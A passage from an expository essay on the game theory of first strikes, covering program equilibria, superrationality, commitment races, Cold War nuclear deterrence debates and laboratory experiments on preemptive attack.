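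Tennenholtz also shows that peace is only one of many program equilibria. Players can sustain any outcome they could produce by choosing their strategies independently, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In this game, that minimum is 0.40. Extortion can therefore be an equilibrium too. For example, both players could submit a program that has A attack with probability 0.29 while B always holds, and that attacks anyone who submits a different program. A's expected payoff is then 0.54 and B's is just over 0.40, and B can't do better by changing its program.

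### Peaceful programs that attack each other

The matching program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one of two such programs would make them treat each other as enemies, even though a comment has no effect on what a program does. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to draw up the list in advance.

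*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) proposes a program called FairBot, which looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will hold when facing it. FairBot holds if it finds one and attacks otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never holds against a program that attacks it.

Two FairBots both hold when they meet, though this is less obvious because each holds only if it can prove that the other will. The result follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots hold". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and hold, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it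 can also prove that both hold. Each FairBot therefore finds that proof and holds.

This argument doesn't depend on how the programs are written, so FairBots in different programming languages also hold when they face each other. A version that searches only for proofs up to a certain length also works if the limit is high enough.

FairBot gets 0.50 against a program that always holds, although it could get 0.64 by attacking. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which holds only if it can also prove that the other program would attack a program that always attacks. PrudentBot holds against itself and FairBot but attacks programs that always hold, so only programs that would fight back are safe from it.

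*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove how a large neural network will behave. A program can still run such a network without proving anything about it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that holds with a small probability ε. The rest of the time, it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that move.

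When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but each has a chance ε of holding immediately, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. With ε = 0.05, the chain averages 20 runs. The last run holds, every earlier run copies it, and both players hold. A player who always attacks gets 0.412 against this program, less than the 0.50 from peace. However, the program holds against a constant attacker 5% of the time, which lowers its payoff from 0.40 to 0.388.

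With three players, each run would have to start two more, and for small ε the number of runs could grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop. If a program simulates only one rival, chosen at random, it may detect an attack but be unable to determine whether that rival started the fight or was punishing the third player.

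Real players seldom see each other's complete code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models programs that have only partial information about each other, for instance from asking questions or from knowing that the same company made both. In its experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population and displaced others.

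### Players who expect to think alike

Players who can't read each other may still be able to predict each other if they reason in the same way. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argues that if the prisoner's dilemma has a rational answer, every rational player will reach it, just as everyone who correctly divides 507 by 13 gets 39. Rational players will therefore either all attack or all hold. Each prefers the 0.50 from all holding to the 0.40 from all attacking, so each should hold. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and expect the others to do the same.

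In 1983 Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and six cooperated and earned $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, they would each have earned $57. Some cooperators had reasons unrelated to Hofstadter's argument. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector.

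The players need not be exact copies. Suppose a player thinks the other will make the same choice with probability m, whichever choice that is. Holding then gives it 0.50m + 0.16(1 − m), and attacking gives it 0.40m + 0.64(1 − m). Holding is better if m is above 83%. With Hofstadter's payoffs, the threshold is 71%, but two of his friends picked at random would have made the same choice only 56% of the time.

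### Perfect prediction

Hofstadter's argument relies on the players being in identical positions. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends it to players in different positions with the perfectly transparent equilibrium. Fourny assumes that the players are rational and predict each other correctly, and that they would still be rational and predict correctly if one of them had chosen differently. The method removes, round by round, every outcome that gives some player less than that player could guarantee itself.

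In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself 0.40 by attacking. This rules out both outcomes in which one player attacks and the other holds, because the player who holds gets only 0.16. A player who holds can now expect the other to hold too, so holding guarantees 0.50. This rules out mutual attack and leaves peace as the only outcome.

The same steps lead to peace in the assurance game, where both peace and mutual attack are Nash equilibria. Fourny proves that at most one outcome can survive if no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. If an outcome survives, no other would make one player better off without making another worse off.

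In chicken, however, this process removes every outcome. A player can guarantee itself 0.16 by holding, which rules out mutual attack and its payoff of 0.05. Attacking then seems to guarantee 0.64, because in every remaining outcome where one player attacks, the other holds. Every remaining outcome gives at least one player less than 0.64, so the next round removes them all. Under Hofstadter's rule, both players would hold.

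Perfect prediction is a very strong assumption. Fourny points out that the players only have to believe in it. But a player who holds because of this belief gets 0.16 against a rival who doesn't share it.

### The objection that a choice does not cause its copy

Under causal decision theory, a player should make the choice that would cause the best results, and its choice doesn't affect what its copy does. Let q be the probability that the copy attacks. Whatever q is, attacking gives the player 0.14(1 − q) + 0.24q more than holding, so the player should attack. Sidney Nagel, one of the friends who defected in Hofstadter's test, reasoned that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does."

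The dispute is closely related to Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. A predictor who has always been right has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever is in the closed one, but players who take only the closed box leave with $1 million. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) credits Brams and Lewis with pointing out in the 1970s that a prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles this problem.

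Evidential decision theory judges a choice by what it indicates about the world, and recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and holding against a copy of oneself. Fourny gets the same results by supposing instead that the prediction would have been different if the choice had been different.

Two exact copies who follow causal decision theory will each get 0.40, while two who hold will each get 0.50. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still say that attacking is better once the copy's choice is fixed. The same theorist can also endorse program equilibrium, because submitting a different program causes the other program to act differently. Fourny (2019) accordingly describes program equilibrium as "essentially Nashian" in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*. Players who can show each other how they will decide can therefore keep the peace without settling whether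 it is rational to attack an exact copy.

### Races to commit first

Tennenholtz's players submit their programs simultaneously. If one player can instead commit first and the other sees it, being readable can give the first player an advantage. In chicken, as in the crisis game, if A visibly commits to attack before B has chosen, A gets 0.64 and B gets 0.16. Each player therefore has a reason to commit first, but if both commit to attack before learning what the other has done, they get 0.05 each.

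B could instead commit to attack anyone who makes such a commitment, but this deters A only if A learns of it in time. A player who is good at predicting others may even be at a disadvantage, because it learns of their commitments before making its own, and its best response is then to give way.

Players who hurry also commit before they have thought things through. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma version of the running example, each player commits to fight unless it gets what it considers a fair share. If A thinks 0.55 is fair and B thinks 0.50 is, their claims add up to 1.05, so they fight and get 0.40 each. Both would have done better under either player's idea of a fair division.

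B could commit less rigidly, accepting A's demand two thirds of the time and fighting otherwise. A would then expect 0.50 from demanding 0.55, no more than from asking for half. This removes A's reason to ask for more without making war certain, but demanding 0.55 would still lead to war one time in three.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that a player could protect itself by making its own commitment before simulating the other player. The author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the proposal might prevent disaster when the two sides' claims overlap slightly.

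### When a single error is fatal

A player who reads its rival's program has to be sure that the rival will run it. Suppose a rival displays the matching program but has a probability v of secretly running one that attacks. Submitting the matching program then yields 0.50 − 0.34v, and always attacking yields 0.40. Submitting the matching program is better if v is below 29%, or below 20% if the victim of a surprise attack has no chance of winning.

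These limits are generous, but they apply to a single encounter. If the players meet repeatedly and the victim of an undetected attack loses only that round's payoff, a 1% risk of such an attack per round does little harm. If such an attack is always fatal, the same risk leaves a player with only a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds.

Hofstadter describes a game that shows how much the required confidence depends on how harmful one error would be. Twenty people sit in separate rooms, each with a revolver attached to their head and a button they can push. Anyone who pushes it has a 10% chance of dying. If N people refrain, each of them has a 1/N² chance of dying, which is one in 400 if everyone refrains. Refraining is safer as long as at least three others do the same. Hofstadter worries that even a slight doubt could spread through the group, much as fear does in the Hobbesian trap.

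In a harsher version, pushing carries a 50% chance of death. Nobody dies if everyone refrains, but if even one person pushes, all those who refrained die. Suppose each of the other nineteen people refrains independently with the same probability. Refraining is the safer choice if that probability is above about 18% in the first version, but above 96% in the harsher one. If inspections raised the probability from 90% to 97%, the best choice would change from pushing to refraining in the harsher version, but would still be refraining in the first.

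## The nuclear war that game theory was said to predict

The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't read each other's plans the way programs can. For four decades each had weapons that might have crippled the other, but neither attacked. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, argues that this record discredits game theory as a guide to conflict, because under its usual assumptions the theory predicted a nuclear war. Zagare (2018), in *Explaining the Long Peace*, replies that the prediction came from choosing the wrong game.

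### The case against game theory

Field, an economist, reasons in five steps:

1. Nuclear rivals face a prisoner's dilemma as long as an attack has some chance of destroying the other side's weapons or its will to retaliate. They play only once, because a nuclear war leaves no second round.
2. Attack is dominant in a prisoner's dilemma, so rational, self-regarding players must attack.
3. John von Neumann, who helped to found game theory and worked on the hydrogen bomb, understood this and urged the United States to attack at once.
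4. No attack came.
5. Game theory therefore can't predict what nuclear rivals will do, or tell them what they should do.

In this argument, a self-regarding player prefers more material goods to fewer and life to death. A suicide bomber may be rational but is not self-regarding. Field wants a narrow definition because a theory that allows any preference can't be tested. Whatever people did, an economist could say they must have wanted to do it.

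Field sees two ways to reconcile the theory with the absence of nuclear war. Either the Cold War was not a prisoner's dilemma, or the players were not purely self-interested. He chooses the second explanation. He thinks evolution has left most people reluctant to strike first and ready to retaliate even when they gain nothing by it, and that deterrence needs both tendencies.

The first step is weak because a prisoner's dilemma requires attacking alone to be better than peace (W > P), and "some chance" of disarming a rival does not guarantee that. Even a purely self-interested state that values complete victory at 1, peace at 0.9 and suffering retaliation at 0 should attack only if it is more than 90% sure that no retaliation will follow.

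Field answers that a self-regarding victim would not retaliate. He imagines an American submarine commander who is ordered to fire on Soviet cities after New York, Chicago and Los Angeles have been destroyed. Firing would kill thirty million people and bring nobody back. But before striking, the attacker would have to be more than 90% sure that the commander would reason this way.

Field accepts that a rational state might hold fire if it thinks its rival irrational enough to retaliate. He objects that for both to hold fire, each must believe that it alone is rational, and they can't both be right. But neither has to be wrongly certain that the other is irrational. Two self-regarding states can each hold fire because each sees a 15% chance that the other would retaliate in anger.

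### Preventive war in Washington

Von Neumann's advice was, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Shortly before he died in 1957, he told the philosopher Hilary Putnam he was certain there would be a nuclear war and everyone would die in it.

Field shows that such views were common in Washington. In 1946 Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make nuclear weapons, and would destroy the means of any that tried. In 1953 a committee under the retired general James Doolittle proposed giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or risk nuclear war. A year later a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that the country consider deliberately bringing on a war in the near future. President Eisenhower rejected both ideas, and in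 late 1954 approved a policy paper that ruled out preventive war. Three members of the Gaither Committee, an advisory panel, raised the idea of preventive war again in 1957. The public was less supportive, with 13% in a 1954 Gallup poll agreeing with going to war while the United States still had the advantage in nuclear weapons.

The war plan that took effect in April 1961 gave the advocates part of what they wanted. If Soviet forces attacked Western Europe, or seemed about to, the president could order a strike with all 3,423 available weapons on the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China. Planners expected it to kill 285 million Russians and Chinese.

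The best test of the theory came that September. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was threatening the Western position in Berlin, and American intelligence had just concluded that the Soviet Union had only four working intercontinental missiles. Carl Kaysen, an adviser to President Kennedy, drew up a plan for a first strike on Soviet forces that might limit American deaths to between five and thirteen million. The administration rejected it, even as a contingency. That same month, Thomas Schelling ran war games for senior American strategists and couldn't get either team to use nuclear weapons, however hard he provoked them.

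Field takes this as evidence of a human inhibition against striking first. Kaysen's figures also fit a simpler explanation, that a state content with peace could decline to strike first out of self-interest alone. Five to thirteen million people were about 3% to 7% of the American population, and Kaysen warned that a few large weapons could wipe out New York and Chicago.

The support for preventive war also does not show that game theory recommended it. Groves wrote his memorandum four years before Nash defined his equilibrium, and a general can want to destroy a rival's weapons before they are ready even if he knows no game theory.

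### Was it a prisoner's dilemma?

Zagare, a political scientist, doubts that von Neumann thought of the Cold War as a prisoner's dilemma. William Poundstone, whose book is the main source for the claim, thought it unlikely that anyone did around 1950. Poundstone thought that if von Neumann had any game in mind, it was more likely a zero-sum game.

Zagare also points out that moving first brings no advantage in a prisoner's dilemma. If A moves first and B sees the move, B attacks whatever A has done, so A attacks too and both get the payoff from mutual attack. The result is the same if B moves first.

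This objection weakens the third step more than the second. Attack is dominant in a prisoner's dilemma with or without a first-mover advantage, so a player in that game should still attack. But the game can't explain von Neumann's hurry. The advantage of bombing the enemy's weapons before they leave the ground would explain it, but that requires a game with a second move.

Chicken rewards the first mover, and Zagare thinks that if von Neumann had a model in mind, it was probably chicken rather than the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, the victim of an attack would rather lose than fight, which is how Field describes a self-regarding victim. In a prisoner's dilemma, the victim prefers mutual attack to losing, so it would retaliate. Zagare concludes that Field relies on the prisoner's dilemma to show that both sides must attack, but on chicken to show that neither would hit back.

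One possible defence is that firing at the same moment as the enemy may destroy some of its weapons before they are used, whereas firing an hour later may destroy only cities. A self-interested state could then want to join a war as it began but see no point in retaliating later. This defence works only if mutual attack and retaliation are different outcomes with different payoffs.

Zagare's remaining objection is that standard game theory requires preferences to be consistent but not necessarily selfish. The people who urged a first strike were no more rational than Eisenhower, who refused.

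### A deterrence game in which peace survives

To show that rational players with a prisoner's dilemma's preferences can keep the peace, Zagare uses the Generalized Mutual Deterrence Game, which he developed with Marc Kilgour. It adds a chance to retaliate:

- Both players first choose whether to hold or attack, without seeing the other's choice.
- If both hold, the status quo continues. If both attack, there is conflict.
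- If only one attacks, the other decides whether to retaliate. Retaliation leads to conflict, and otherwise the attacker wins.

Each player ranks the outcomes as in the prisoner's dilemma: 4 for winning, 3 for the status quo, 2 for conflict and 1 for losing. Each cell of the table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other holds, never retaliates | Other holds, retaliates if attacked | Other attacks at once |
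|---|---|---|---|
| Player holds, never retaliates | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Player holds, retaliates if attacked | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Player attacks at once | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

If both players hold and plan to retaliate, each gets 3, and a player who attacked instead would get 2. This is an equilibrium, and it is subgame perfect because a player who has been attacked prefers conflict to losing. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium. Zagare counts five equilibria because his version also specifies what a player who attacks at once would have done if it had held. Four of the five are mutual attack and differ only in those unused plans.

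Peace is more stable here than in the assurance game, because expecting an attack gives a player no reason to attack. The player gets 2 whether it attacks or holds and then retaliates.

That result depends on treating retaliation as equal to a simultaneous attack, which assumes the first strike destroys none of the victim's ability to retaliate. Zagare acknowledges that this version leaves out a disarming strike. We can add one using the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the running example (W = 0.64, P = 0.50, M = 0.40, S = 0.16). Suppose an attack on a player who holds disarms that player with probability k, and otherwise the victim retaliates and both get 0.40. The attacker's expected payoff is then 0.40 + 0.24k, and the victim's is 0.40 − 0.24k.

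Peace remains an equilibrium as long as k is below about 42%, the same limit as for very patient players in the repeated game. A rival can therefore have a substantial chance of carrying out a disarming strike without making attack dominant, which weakens the first step of the argument against game theory. But the threshold of fear is now 1 − 2.4k, so even a moderate chance of a disarming strike brings back the fear of surprise attack. The threshold falls from 100% when a disarming strike is impossible to 52% when k is 20%, and to 28% when k is 30%.

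Zagare deals with the problem by making each player unsure whether the other would retaliate. Three types of equilibrium in that version are consistent with peace, and in one of them the status quo always survives. However, this doubt is not quite the same as vulnerability. A state that might lose its weapons in an attack has a reason to use them first, and doubt about what its rival wants does not give it that reason. Zagare regards mutual deterrence as rational but fragile.

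### Do payoffs chosen afterwards explain the peace?

Zagare calls game-theoretic models "empty vessels". Analysts have to supply the rules and the preferences, and only evidence can show whether they chose well. One bad model therefore doesn't refute game theory, but analysts can also easily find a model that fits whatever happened. They could have called the Cold War a prisoner's dilemma if it had led to war, and can call it a deterrence game since it didn't. An analyst who infers from the peace that both sides preferred not to attack, and then explains the peace by that preference, has only redescribed what happened.

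A real explanation needs either evidence about the payoffs that is independent of the outcome or a further prediction that could prove false. The retaliation account predicts that states will spend money to protect their weapons and that restraint will weaken when a rival's weapons become vulnerable. The United States did put missiles on submarines from 1960, where they were largely safe from attack. But it did not attack in 1961, when Soviet forces were most exposed. Either a handful of surviving weapons was enough to deter it, or something besides the threat of retaliation restrained it.

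Zagare leaves open why the peace held. It may have rested on mutual deterrence or on the deterrence of only one side. Or neither side may have wanted to upset the existing order, in which case the threats were unnecessary.

Field's own explanation has the same weakness. He says the inhibition against striking first varies between people, and that a skilled leader can overcome it by demonising the enemy. His explanation is therefore consistent with both peace and war, unless someone can predict when the inhibition will fail.

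### The taboo on nuclear weapons

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) called the absence of nuclear war since 1945 a stunning achievement or, failing that, stunning good fortune. He recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had said nuclear war within a decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically disarmed. Schelling added that nobody seemed to find this extravagant.

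Schelling gives a taboo on using nuclear weapons much of the credit for the absence of nuclear war. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, complained about the taboo and wanted to get rid of it. In 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets, just as one would use bullets. But in 1964 President Johnson said that no nuclear weapon was conventional and that no nation had used one for "19 peril-filled years." Schelling takes him to mean that those years were an investment, and that each one made using the weapons a graver step.

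The taboo also seems to have protected countries that could not retaliate. The Soviet Union accepted a humiliating failure in Afghanistan, and as far as Schelling knew, nobody publicly discussed using nuclear weapons there. Fear of a second strike can't easily explain this restraint, but a taboo can, because it attaches political and moral penalties to using the weapons and so lowers W, even against a defenceless enemy.

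Field objects that the taboo can't be a convention in the game theorist's sense, because a convention helps players settle on one of several equilibria and a prisoner's dilemma has only one. The objection is correct if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But if a side would lose more by breaking the taboo than it would gain by attacking, peace is an equilibrium, and the long record of restraint helps explain why each side expects the other to keep to the taboo.

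Such a convention could still be fragile. Schelling says we do not know whether the tradition of not using nuclear weapons would have recovered if Truman had used them in Korea. Horror at their use might have strengthened the taboo, or the weapons might have proved useful and become ordinary.

### Where the idea of strategic stability came from

Cold War strategists called deterrence stable if crises and accidents were unlikely to start a war. Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces this idea to Schelling's training as a Keynesian macroeconomist in the 1940s, whereas many historians assume it came from game theory.

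In the game in Schelling's 1958 paper on surprise attack, the risk of war could not rise gradually, so he turned to a model in which each side keeps adjusting its probability of attacking by mistake. Suppose B raises its probability by s points for each point that A's rises, and A raises its own by t points for each point that B's rises. The increases shrink toward zero if s × t is less than 1 and grow if it is more than 1. If s and t are both one half, for example, each round of increases is a quarter the size of the last. Wilson shows that Schelling had used the same test, and the same kind of graph, to study whether national income would settle down after a shock.

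Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, had argued for years that the United States should protect its bombers from a first strike. In September 1958, after reading Schelling's paper, he used the phrase "stable equilibrium" in his own draft. Strategists soon treated stability and a secure second strike as one idea. According to Wilson, they had attached a new word to policies they already favoured. The game theorist Barry O'Neill goes further and calls game theory's influence on nuclear strategy a "myth".

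If that is right, the Cold War was a poor test of equilibrium analysis as advice, because governments were not following it. Game theory may still be able to describe deterrence, wherever the idea came from. Schelling noted that the point where the two probabilities settle is also an equilibrium of a game in which each side sets its probability once.

### How often do states strike first out of fear?

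States have had many chances to attack a feared rival besides those of the Cold War. *Striking First* (Betts, 2003) distinguishes two kinds of attack. In a pre-emptive war, a state strikes because it believes the enemy is already preparing to attack. In a preventive war, it strikes because it expects to have to fight later, on worse terms.

Betts reports that in 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967. China attacked because it feared that American forces would cross its border, which Betts thinks they almost certainly would not have done. Scholars dispute whether the 1967 war was pre-emptive. Betts argues that pre-emption is rare because a government can seldom tell whether an enemy is preparing to attack or taking precautions. He finds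 preventive wars common if one accepts the attackers' stated reasons, but attackers nearly always claim self-defence.

In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) gets a much higher figure by counting both kinds together. Of 79 wars between states from 1816 to 1997, each with more than a thousand battle casualties, he classes between 19% and 33% as pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29%, or about 23 wars. On average, the states that started them had less than half the power of the states they attacked, which Lindley takes as a sign of desperation.

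This does not refute Reiter, because Lindley's data can't separate pre-emptive wars from preventive ones, and the 23 wars could easily include three pre-emptive ones. The classification is also indirect, since it counts a war as pre-emptive or preventive when a state content with the status quo attacks one that wants to change it. It would therefore miss a state that attacked out of fear but also wanted to change the status quo.

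Reiter's count suggests that fear of imminent attack seldom starts a war by itself. It doesn't measure how often such fear leads to war, because that would require also counting the crises in which frightened governments held back. Few of the wars Reiter counted threatened either side with elimination.

### What one case without a war can show

The superpowers did not fight a nuclear war during the Cold War, so at least one of three claims must be false: that they faced the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, that they had no way to retaliate or otherwise change the game, and that they played their equilibrium strategies. The peace doesn't establish which. It is compatible with an assurance game, a game in which holding fire was dominant, a deterrence game, and even chicken, where the mixed equilibrium sometimes produces peace by chance.

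The absence of nuclear war counts heavily against anyone who thought war was certain. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of forty years without a nuclear war would have been about 1.5%. That chance would have been 13% at a risk of 5% a year and 67% at 1%. So the record makes von Neumann's forecast look badly wrong but hardly distinguishes a risk of 1% a year from no risk.

Near misses add some evidence. American bombers stood on hair-trigger alert during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and Field writes that Kennedy came under strong pressure to use nuclear weapons. Field also writes that in 1983 Soviet leaders became convinced that the United States was preparing a first strike. Wilson describes a 1958 news report that American bombers had taken off after radar operators mistook meteorites and birds for an attack. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, warned that two such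 fleets could meet over the Arctic and each conclude that war had begun.

These episodes support different conclusions. When leaders feared an attack and still held back, their restraint is some evidence that they thought war worse than waiting, or that their fear never reached the threshold. False alarms are evidence about accidents, which can destroy both sides even when peace is an equilibrium and each wants to keep it. Three crises that each had a one-in-five chance of war would all pass without one about half the time, so the absence of war doesn't show that the crises were safe. To judge that, historians need records of what the leaders believed and what losses they would have accepted.

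## What people and language models do in attack games

In a laboratory, experimenters can set the rules and the money at stake, run the same game with hundreds of people, and ask them afterwards what they expected. The Cold War happened only once, and historians still dispute what each side wanted. But experimenters can't control what people care about, and the equilibrium predictions for these experiments assume that players want only to earn money for themselves. If a prediction fails, either the players did not reach an equilibrium or they cared about something besides their own earnings.

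### The preemptive strike game

In 2013 Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi introduced a game in which two strangers sit at separate computers, each with 1,500 yen and a button on the screen. If neither presses the button within a minute, both keep their money. Otherwise, the first to press pays 100 yen, and the other loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press.

A lone attacker gets 1,400 yen and the victim gets 500, while each player gets 1,500 if neither attacks. If both attack, each has about an even chance of pressing first, so each gets 950 yen on average. This is an assurance game, in which a player should attack if they think the chance of being attacked is above 18%.

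Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017) found in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* that about half of the players attacked. To find out why, they ran another version in which only one player in each pair could attack. That player had nothing to fear, but might still attack out of spite, to leave the other worse off. Only one of 26 did, which is strong evidence that most attackers in the original version acted out of fear.

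Later experiments used different sums of money. In a 2016 experiment, each player started with 500 yen, an attacker paid 100 and a victim lost 400. These payoffs are the same as in the assurance version of the running example if 1,000 yen is the whole resource. The table shows the results when individuals played each other.

| Experiment | Starting money | Victim's loss | Threshold of fear | Participants | Attacked |
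|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, first study | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | 32 | 50% |
| 2013, second study | 1,500 yen | 1,000 yen | 18% | 132 | 30% |
| 2016 | 500 yen | 400 yen | 40% | 50 | 42% |
| 2017 | 1,000 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 176 | 19% |

In the two pure equilibria, either nobody attacks or everybody does, and neither happened. In the mixed equilibrium, the share of attackers equals the threshold of fear. The 2016 result is close to that, but probably by coincidence, since the mixed equilibrium also wrongly implies that the 2013 game would have the fewest attacks. More plausibly, people held different beliefs about their opponents, and those who were frightened enough attacked.

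Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, calls holding "clearly a better choice" and says players had no reasonable expectation of an attack. But when half of all players attack, a player who holds can expect 1,000 yen and one who attacks 1,175, so the frightened players in the first study were right. In the 2017 experiment, 19% attacked and frightened players were wrong, because holding earned about 903 yen on average and attacking 861.

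Answers to the 2017 questionnaire also suggest that people attacked out of fear. Of the 176 participants, 157 said they would be more satisfied if neither player attacked than if they attacked successfully, and only five said the opposite. Among the 34 attackers, 17 preferred that neither attack, 12 were indifferent and five preferred a successful attack. Attackers were also more worried that the other player would press first, averaging 5.5 on a seven-point scale against 3.7 for the rest. Participants answered after the game, so some may have been justifying what they had done. The version with one working button is better evidence because it does not rely on self-reports.

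Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi also divided the players into groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The attack rate was 19% whether the opponent came from the same group or the other one. Men attacked more often than women, 30% against 5%. The 2013 studies had found no significant difference, and the researchers could only speculate about the reason.

### When groups decide

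Governments are groups, and groups may behave differently from individuals. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had 399 students play the 500-yen game alone or in groups of three. Each group had five minutes to discuss whether to press its single button. Every member won or lost as much as an individual player would, so the equilibria and the 40% threshold were the same in all conditions.

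The researchers expected more attacks against groups, because people tend to see groups as more aggressive than individuals. Their test statistics imply these attack rates:

| | Against an individual | Against a group |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 42% | 34% |
| Group | 72% | 44% |

Groups facing an individual attacked far more often than anyone else. Mifune and colleagues suggest that these groups may have wrongly expected a frightened individual to attack. The groups may also have felt more threatened, because an attack on three people destroys 1,200 yen in total, compared with 400 for an attack on one person.

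Individuals and groups misjudged each other. Groups attacked individuals 72% of the time, so an individual could expect 292 yen from attacking and only 212 from holding, yet only 34% of individuals attacked. At that rate, a group would have done slightly better to hold. Attack rates varied from 34% to 72% while each person's payoffs stayed the same, so payoffs alone do not determine how often people attack.

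### Fear of spite

In the preemptive strike game, attacking is the best response to a player who is about to attack. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) studied a longer game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds. In any round, either player can "deactivate" the other, who then loses all earnings so far, earns much less from then on and can never strike back.

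An attack brings the attacker no money, so players who cared only about money would never attack. Abbink and colleagues report in their later study of arms races that up to 80% of players still did. Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust could considerably reduce hostility.

The fear spirals described earlier start from a few players who would attack unprovoked. This experiment suggests that a spiral can start without any such players, as long as people believe there might be some.

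### Arms races in the laboratory

In the arms race experiment, 228 students played in pairs. In each of 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. Players could strike in any of these rounds, or in a thirteenth, at a cost of AU$1.50. If the striker had more rockets, the victim lost all previous lottery winnings, kept only 10% of later ones and could not strike back. If the players had equal numbers of rockets, a strike destroyed both players.

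A strike in the last round costs money and gains nothing, so backward induction leaves only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which nobody buys rockets or strikes. Abbink and colleagues tested four versions of the game.

| Version | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 29 | 45% | AU$7.22 |
| Rockets are hidden | 29 | 10% | AU$7.60 |
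| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | AU$2.43 |
| Half a rocket ahead, with trade | 26 | 27% | AU$3.27 |

The prediction fails in all four versions, but a little doubt is enough to upset it. The lotteries paid roughly AU$30 in total, so a strike costing AU$1.50 was worthwhile if it removed a 5% risk of losing everything. Some doubt was reasonable, since three players in the first version struck in the last round, when they had nothing left to fear. Of those who bought rockets in the first two versions, 82% said it was for protection, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to strike.

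When rockets were visible, one player got ahead in rockets in 17 of the 29 pairs, and 13 of those 17 pairs ended in a strike. Nine of the strikes came as soon as one player was a rocket ahead. When rockets were hidden, players bought about as many but could never be sure that a strike was safe.

Giving one player a head start made strikes more common. Chassang and Padro i Miquel showed that unequal strength can keep the peace, but in their example the strong player was so far ahead that striking first hardly mattered. In the experiment, the weaker player could overtake a lead of half a rocket with one purchase. Of the 21 strikes in this version, 15 came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. This suggests that a secure lead makes the stronger player less likely to strike, although peaceful pairs also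 had more rounds to build up a gap.

In the version with trade, the players could divide AU$7 in each round instead of taking their lottery winnings. They nearly always agreed, usually on an equal split. A strike ended the trade, which cost the striker about AU$1 in every later round. The share of pairs with a strike fell from 70% without trade to 27% with it. This supports Salib and Goldstein's argument that trade can discourage attack, but these players had only safety to gain from a strike, while a successful attacker in Salib and Goldstein's model also takes the victim's resources.

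### Preventive war in the laboratory

In theory, a player losing power may fight now to avoid a bad settlement later. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested this in *Preventive Wars* with 470 students, who played 20 rounds each. In the basic version, a rising player and a declining player divide 10 tokens in each of two stages. The rising player makes an offer at each stage, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight costs each player 5 tokens, cancels any earlier division and gives the winner all 20.

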